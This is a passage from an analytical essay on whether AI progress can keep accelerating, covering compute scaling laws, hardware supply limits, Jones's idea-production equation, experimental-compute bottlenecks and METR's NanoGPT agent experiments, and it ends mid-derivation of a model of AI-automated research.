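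### When better algorithms need more hardware

Whether a better algorithm increases capability may depend on how much compute is available. Let C be capability, A algorithmic efficiency and T training compute, all in arbitrary units. If C = A·T, a better algorithm always helps. If C = min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, a better algorithm helps only while A is below T.

| A | T | A·T | min(A, T)·T |
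|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

Under the second formula, raising A from 10 to 1,000 does not increase capability while T stays at 10. Once T doubles, capability quadruples. An observer who expected capability to double along with compute would attribute the rest of the gain to algorithmic progress made that year, even though the discovery was older and had no effect until hardware improved.

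This matters for Good's intelligence explosion because the fastest version relies on machines improving their own software while the number of chips stays fixed. The gains from software can build on each other under the first formula, but under the second they stop once A reaches T, however intelligent the machines are.

The real relationship seems to lie between the two formulas. A Transformer beats an LSTM even in very small runs, and Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data with compute held constant. Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which could not continue for long under the second formula. Anthropic may be a more recent example. According to Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and ruled out faster growth in training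 compute as the cause. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

So better methods help on fixed hardware. But researchers measured the rates of 3 or 10 times a year while compute was growing several-fold a year, and those rates probably include some gains that were possible only in larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would probably rise more slowly. Methods that help only at scale are also hard to recognise in small trials, so research itself may depend on computing power for experiments.

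### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that the returns on compute are much worse than people think. He examines the scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's loss to the resources used in training. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

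If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. A complexity theorist would class this as polynomial and therefore tractable, but Ord notes that polynomials in computer science rarely have powers above 3. He finds even worse returns in OpenAI's results for its o1 model. Each equal gain in the model's score on a mathematics competition required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Steady gains thus required exponentially growing resources, as they do when a program solves a problem by trying every possibility.

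Ord adds that better algorithms do not fix this, because they divide the compute required by a constant without changing the exponent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support his claim. Changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected the exponent, but the Transformer itself had a better exponent than the LSTM. A new design can therefore improve the scaling, even if such designs are rare.

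The paradox is weak because it measures progress in loss, which is already a logarithm. A model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among about 403 (e⁶) equally likely options. At a loss of 3, it is choosing among about 20, so halving the loss is a very large improvement. Halving it again, to 1.5, may be impossible, because even a perfect reader cannot predict exactly what a writer will put next. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the lowest possible loss for the text they used is 1.9.

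Small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers loss by only 19 percent, yet users saw a clear leap each time.

The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, gives a more direct comparison. By Ho and colleagues' 2025 conversion, the best models' horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows three- to tenfold, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold. Doubling the horizon would then take roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much effective compute, far less than a million times as much. This comparison overstates the gains from training, though, because developers also let recent models use more compute while answering,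 and have trained them heavily on tasks with checkable answers, like METR's software tasks.

Ord himself accepts that the effects of AI in the world may scale much better than its technical scores. What a company can charge might rise faster than its costs, so that revenue from each model funds the next. OpenAI has published figures in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year, but these don't show whether one caused the other. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord doubted that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, and suggested that growing revenue may instead have allowed OpenAI to buy more compute.

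Improving AI may be tractable despite the paradox, since developers who increased compute fivefold a year would multiply it a millionfold in under nine years. But the paradox does show that progress through scale depends on exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue for ever. Ord expects compute scaling to become perhaps half as important to progress as it has been since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He allows that somebody may find a new way to turn compute into capability, as developers did with reasoning models.

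### Limits on hardware

Growth in compute requires chips, electricity, buildings and money. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The largest one that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's planned Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Training compute is growing faster than this, at fivefold a year, so developers who want to stay on that trend will have to devote more of their chips to a single training run or link several sites.

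The world's supply of new chips sets a broader limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer can expand its computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. If a company held a tenth of the world's AI computing power and expanded fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double each year and reach 100% in a little over three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the leading companies can still expand this way, but may run out of room within a few years.

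After that, progress would speed up only if the whole industry built infrastructure faster, and companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending grows fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring its annual bill to about $2.6 trillion. Investors would pay that much only if AI were earning a substantial part of the world's income.

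A better algorithm needs no new factory or power station, and a developer can use it on existing chips as soon as it works. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's efficiency. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, but finding those improvements takes researchers and experiments.

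If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of chips, and efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. That is about three quarters as many doublings a year. The loss would be larger if some of the efficiency gains came from scale, because slower growth in hardware would then also slow measured progress in software. For example, the measured efficiency of an unchanged Transformer rises 63 percent a year when budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, but on the same curve it would rise about 37 percent if budgets grew 2.5-fold.

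## Whether improvements become harder to find

Better algorithms could keep AI improving after growth in hardware slows, but researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Some people conclude that AI research will run out of accessible ideas, after which more spending would buy almost nothing. That would make further improvement intractable in the practical sense. A milder claim is that ideas never run out but each costs more to find than the last, which would make improvement intractable only if costs rose beyond what anyone could pay.

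### Jones's equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including AI. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them work on the same idea or wait for each other's results. A laboratory that wants to finish in half the time then needs four times as many people and pays for twice as many hours of work.

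The exponent β describes how fast the easy ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0, a one percent improvement always takes the same effort. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth the same researchers achieve. A negative β would mean that discoveries make later ones easier to find.

Both exponents may change over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that λ cannot stay constant as the number of researchers grows, so forecasters also need to know how quickly people get better at using many researchers at once.

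The equation shows how steady progress can coexist with falling output per researcher. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and a field with 100 researchers is doubling its efficiency every year. To keep up this pace, it has to expand its workforce 1.41-fold a year:

| Year | Efficiency | Researchers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 4 | 16 | 400 | 100% | 0.25% |
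| 10 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 100% | 0.03% |

By year 10 each researcher contributes 1/32 as much as at the start, yet efficiency is growing as fast as ever. If the field then stops hiring, the next doubling takes 14 months and the one after that takes 20. In the ten years after hiring stops, efficiency rises about 20-fold instead of 1,024-fold. Progress slows but never stops, because Jones's equation sets no upper limit on efficiency.

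### Chips and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth rate of some output in each of several industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, with the number of researchers behind it. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Its best-known result, on Moore's law, is that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

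If the density of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for four decades, it rose about a millionfold, while research effort grew only about 7 percent a year. Ideas got much harder to find, but chip-makers increased their research effort enough to keep finding them.

The figures for the US economy are less encouraging. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew 5.15 percent a year, while total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew only 1.41 percent a year.

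*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the US data and found that λ and β are hard to estimate separately. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. The data are even compatible with a λ of zero, which would mean measured research effort had no effect on productivity. This is hard to believe. It is more likely that spending on patents, software and the like is a poor measure of the relevant research. Bloom and colleagues knew of this difficulty, and left out the falling price of light because they could not count all the work on generators, bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it.

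### Reading the return from two growth rates

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research (r), matters most for the future. If r is 2 and research effort grows 10 percent a year, efficiency growth eventually settles at 20 percent a year.

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research effort. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate form of Jones's equation and following the change over time gives

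d(log g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, so the return to research, λ/β, equals the ratio of the two growth rates, g_A/g_R.

This shortcut fails when growth is not steady. In the imaginary field above, r is 2, and while the field keeps hiring, the ratio of growth rates is also 2. Once hiring stops, efficiency continues to rise but effort doesn't, so the ratio becomes infinite. In general, the ratio overestimates r when progress is slowing and underestimates it when progress is speeding up.

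The chess program Stockfish shows how large the error can be. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, counting 100 Elo points as about a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, and the ratio of the two suggests a return of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. By that estimate, testing would have to grow by about two thirds a year to keep efficiency growing at 55 percent.

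### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they combined deliberately vague starting assumptions with one published rate of efficiency growth and the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
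| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of their ranges extend below 1. The highest estimate has a weak basis. Its two-year doubling comes from combining the usual pace of Moore's law with a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

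Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For translation, estimates of the doubling time were 4 and 6 months. For language models, Forethought settles on about 6 months, midway between Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months for training and an estimate that the price of running a model halves roughly every 4 months. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce that price, so 6 months may be too optimistic.

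Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms in general, which shows that some lines of research do stall. On very large problems, close to half of the types of algorithm had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. People are also more likely to measure efficiency in fields where it is rising, which would make the table above show faster improvement than software as a whole has had.

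For today's AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Other published figures would change this substantially. If efficiency grew tenfold and effort only doubled, the return would be 3.3. Effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how much the companies spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, so they can't weight these inputs properly.

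A return near or above 1 would matter most if AI did the research, because better algorithms would then add to research effort. Human researchers alone cannot sustain the present growth in effort. A company that started with 3,000 researchers and tripled that number every year would need 177 million after ten years. If growth in effort slowed to 10 percent a year and the return were 1.4, efficiency growth would settle at 14 percent a year, far below the rates of recent years.

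### The apple-picking model

Which ideas are accessible depends on who is looking. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, to a cheap robot that picks apples alongside a person but reaches only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let p and q be the rates at which the person and the robot find apples for each dollar. After spending x on the person and y on the robot, the share of apples left on the tree is

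h·e^(−px−qy) + (1−h)·e^(−px).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can. Suppose the robot reaches half the apples and finds them ten times as fast for the money (p = 0.1 and q = 1 per $1,000):

| Spending | Picked by the person alone | Picked by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 32% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 50% |
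| $10,000 | 63% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 50% |

The robot and the person achieve equal results at about $6,900. Spending another $6,900 on the robot would gain almost nothing, whereas spending it on the person would complete half of what remained. So an agent that can do one researcher's work for a week cannot do two weeks' work by running twice.

The cheapest plan is to use the robot for the first $2,200 and then switch to the person. By then the robot has picked 44 percent of the apples, which would have cost $5,900 by hand. After the switch, the person picks the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. In this model, an AI agent gives research a one-time jump, and another jump requires a better agent or new ideas from people.

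Whether better agents could keep the process going by themselves depends on where the apples are. Cunningham and Shetty also consider a robot that grows taller as apples accumulate. Its growth sustains itself only if apples are dense enough just above its current reach that each gain in height leads to a larger one.

The examples they collected up to spring 2026 mostly fit. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11 percent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but many of them only adjusted settings. People have made deeper discoveries on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One was Muon, a training method that cut the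 time by 21 percent and is now used for very large models. Two of the AI contributions to the contest improved the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent.

The model leaves out some ways in which agents might do better. It has a fixed stock of apples, while a human discovery such as Muon can create new settings for an agent to tune. It also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant. The estimates of how far agents can reach are imprecise, since Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' contribution at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

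### Agents and people on NanoGPT

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent makes more progress than a person and above which it makes less. Contestants in the speedrun try to reach a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

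METR first estimated how much human labour these gains took. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent, or 14 hours for each one percent. An AI model then used the code and discussions to estimate the effort behind every record. METR scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' own and arrived at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each one percent.

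The cost of each one percent improvement hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β close to 0. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Early records were much cheaper, at around $200 per one percent, because contestants were mostly adopting techniques that others had already paid to develop. The contributors also said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

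METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and reran their solutions many times to separate real gains from luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, shortened training by about 1.5 percent and 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, mainly because some changes were too closely fitted to the exact target. All these horizons are far below the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest.

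The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost is probably above $2,500. One contributor reported about 500 further hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR did not count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the contributors reported on average for the six records. The agents were also at a disadvantage because their starting point already included improvements made by AI. Most of their costs came from wasteful experiments.

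Even so, all the useful runs showed quick gains followed by much slower ones, as the apple-picking model predicts. The newer AI models also got further than the older ones. The limit METR found therefore applies to particular agents, and people were still finding improvements beyond it.

### When a higher price becomes a barrier

Jones's equation can show how large a rise in cost has to be before it stops progress. If λ is 1, the total research effort needed to reach a given efficiency grows as A^(1/r). Suppose researchers have put 10,000 person-years into AI so far, a round figure that Cunningham and Shetty use for illustration. The further effort required would be:

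| Return to research | To double efficiency | To raise it 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 6,200 person-years | 1.2 million person-years |
| 0.825 (Stockfish) | 13,000 person-years | 45 million person-years |
| 0.32 (US economy, as Bloom and colleagues estimate it) | 77,000 person-years | 26 trillion person-years |

At METR's assumed salary of $300,000 a year, the next doubling would cost between $2 billion and $23 billion. Large AI companies could pay that even at the lowest return. Whether a thousandfold gain is feasible depends on the return. At computer vision's return, the salaries would total about $370 billion, well under half of what companies spend on AI infrastructure in a year. At Stockfish's return, they would total about $13 trillion, which the world could pay only over decades. At the US economy's return, everyone alive would have to do research for some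 3,000 years, and it would be fair to call the task intractable.

These sums leave out the cost of computing power for experiments, and duplicated effort would raise them further. But the value of an improvement rises with the amount of computing it applies to. At Anthropic's current spending on compute, a one percent saving would be worth nearly $100 million a quarter, almost 40,000 times what a one percent gain costs on NanoGPT. Improvements can therefore become far more expensive to find and still be worth looking for.

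Most of the estimates for software fall in the range where diminishing returns make progress harder without stopping it, though the data are too poor to rule out much lower returns. The estimates also can't rule out a ceiling, because Jones's equation doesn't include one. Near a ceiling, the effort needed for each further one percent improvement would climb steeply, as it did for the agents on NanoGPT. For people, it stayed flat through the last doubling of speed, but one doubling on a very small model is weak evidence about the next ten doublings on a large one.

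## Whether research is limited by computing power for experiments

Finding a better algorithm takes computing power as well as researchers' work. Researchers can seldom predict from theory how a change in design or data will affect a large model, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. If all of a company's chips are busy with such experiments, hiring more people or running more AI agents may do little to speed up its research. Further improvement would still be tractable, because the company could buy more chips, but the chips that already exist would limit how much progress could speed up.

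### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went on the final training runs of released models. The other 90 percent paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that never came out. The total is approximate because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

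Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

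MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one group of models, and falls to 12.2 percent if those models are excluded. These are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports direct measurements of the computing used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, including failed runs and searches for good settings, took 82.2 percent of the 8.34 million chip-hours. Its share was 68.5 percent in pre-training and above 91 percent in every stage of post-training. For an earlier, simpler family of models, development took about half of the total. Each stage that developers add brings its own settings and data to test. According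 to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the theory of post-training is less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning, so they had to run multiple experiments to find good settings.

Experiments are therefore expensive, but this alone does not show that research would stall without more of them. A company might spend heavily on experiments because computing power is a good replacement for scarce researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. If two thirds of the budget goes to experiments, one percent more computing power for them would raise research effort by about 0.67 percent. This holds only for small changes, and the effect of having ten or a thousand times as many researchers depends on how well one input can replace the other.

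### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Economists often describe two such inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With L for research labour (human or AI), E for experimental compute and R for research effort, it is

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily companies can replace one input with the other. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. At σ = 1, where it would divide by zero, the formula takes the limiting form E^γ · L^(1−γ).

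Suppose that the weights are equal, that labour, compute and effort all start at 1, and that labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to

1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.82.

If σ is 1, effort rises to the square root of 10, or 3.16. If σ is 2, it rises to (½ + ½√10)², or 4.33. The differences become much larger as labour grows:

| Increase in labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
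|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column, adding labour shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero, but the ½ for compute remains, so effort can never reach 2, however many researchers the company adds. Every elasticity below 1 implies such a ceiling, which is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when the weights are equal. There is no ceiling when the elasticity is 1 or above.

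Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this function with Jones's equation to find when software alone could cause an explosion. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires a return to research above 1, as it would if experiments needed no compute. If σ is exactly 1, the return must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. Of Erdil and colleagues' central estimates for software, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

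If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if discoveries make later discoveries easier to find (a negative β). In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and the evidence that ideas get harder to find supports their view.

### One dataset, two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. Companies that could easily replace labour with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee. For a company that minimises its costs,

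ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is pay and p is the price of compute. If pay doubled relative to the price of compute and companies then used four times as much compute per employee, σ would be 2.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour replaces compute easily, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research effort.

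Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best models, rather than on the total amount of compute. They measured this number by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. Because training runs grew so fast, the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

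Whitfill and Wu report similar results from all their checks, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting effort, so it would matter only very late. The estimate is also close enough to 1 that there may be no ceiling.

The weakest data are on research compute, which companies seldom publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate uses no real information about how that number varied.

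The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final runs as on them. An error by a constant factor would not affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would. For the Olmo models, the ratio rose from about 1 to 4.6.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive", partly because of the quality of the data and partly because nobody knows whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. The baseline estimate applies if they don't, while the estimate near zero applies if they need compute in proportion to the size of training runs.

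### Whether small experiments are enough

One reason to expect experiments to need more compute is that small ones can mislead. Some gains, like the Transformer's, increase with scale, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If researchers can trust only experiments near the size of the final run, better algorithms will not give them more experiments. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute for experiments as for its final run, so it can test ten ideas at full scale. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company will probably train a better final model on the same number of chips, and an experiment of matching size will still take a tenth of its research compute.

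Tom Davidson collected the replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. The simplest reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate. The company above could test 10,000 ideas instead of ten if it ran each experiment at a thousandth of full scale. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in experiment size leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. Researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the final run to avoid the limit, which Davidson thinks they might do.

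Abundant AI labour could also think longer about which ideas to test, design more informative trials, and stop failing ones early. If one trial in 50 now yields an improvement, raising that to one in ten would give five times as many discoveries from the same chips. In this example, the gain from better selection could never exceed 50-fold, because every trial would then succeed. Davidson's imagined sceptic similarly argues that once researchers have fully optimised their experiments, progress will slow as ideas get harder to find.

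More efficient training is a better reply, because efficiency can keep rising for as long as algorithms improve. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of any given capability without buying more chips. This helps only if researchers can still learn something useful about much better models from those experiments.

Davidson also points out that for ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it has not. This is good evidence that experiments have not been the limit so far, but weaker evidence about a future with millions of AI researchers. Skilled labour may have been the scarcer input until now, in which case hiring more researchers would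 have helped even as full-scale experiments became rarer. Once labour is abundant, experiments could become the limit for the first time.

### Davidson's estimate of the ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that experiments would probably limit a software-driven acceleration, citing an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that elasticity would limit AI software progress to five or six times its present pace. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

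He gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have.

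Davidson mainly objects that the ceilings are implausibly low. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve ten times as fast as today. His view draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so it is an informed guess. He thinks σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher.

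He argues that within this range, the exact value of σ makes little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. That seems to understate the difference, because by his own formula a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. His case that manufacturing is a poor guide is stronger than his case for any particular value of σ.

Davidson very tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will at some point raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a newer model that covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, but it acknowledges that a lack of compute for experiments could slow progress.

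### If growth in compute slows

If compute for experiments does limit research, slower growth in compute would make final training runs smaller than they would otherwise be, and researchers would discover fewer improvements to use in them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the combined effect on METR's time horizon.

They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input. Once growth is steady, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is the return to research. If the horizon rises as effective compute to the power s, and both kinds of compute grow at rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

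s × (1 + r) × g.

If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for r. With these figures, each doubling of both kinds of compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.85.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption about s by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. A single value of s explained about 91 percent of the variation, although the largest models gained less than that value predicted. The researchers had to infer many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they do not consider the test decisive.

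The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, that milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest they might, even a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

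Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them. But as Whitfill and colleagues say, the main model leaves out AI labour, so it rules out a software-driven acceleration by assumption. Their dates therefore depend on assuming that compute is the limit, and are not evidence that it is.

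METR researchers expected a milder effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wrote that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. They also expected AI to speed up research substantially once its horizon reached tens of hours.

Recent progress does not fit well with a strict link between compute and horizons. The horizon doubled every seven months in the forecast's old trend, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to seven months. METR thinks that Anthropic's recent speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Growth in experimental compute could still explain it, since outsiders cannot see how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Another possible explanation is that AI agents were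 already doing some of the research.

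## What happens when AI does part of the research

Once AI agents do some of the research, better algorithms make the agents more capable, which adds to the research effort that finds still better algorithms. This loop does not guarantee acceleration. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, but chip-makers still needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace. AI progress will speed up by itself only if each improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If it adds less, improvement remains tractable, but people have to keep adding researchers and chips to maintain the pace.

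### AI labour in Jones's equation

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When algorithmic efficiency A doubles, those chips can run about twice as many AI researchers of a given ability, provided that running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one. Research effort R is then proportional to A. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, turns Jones's equation into

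dA/dt = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

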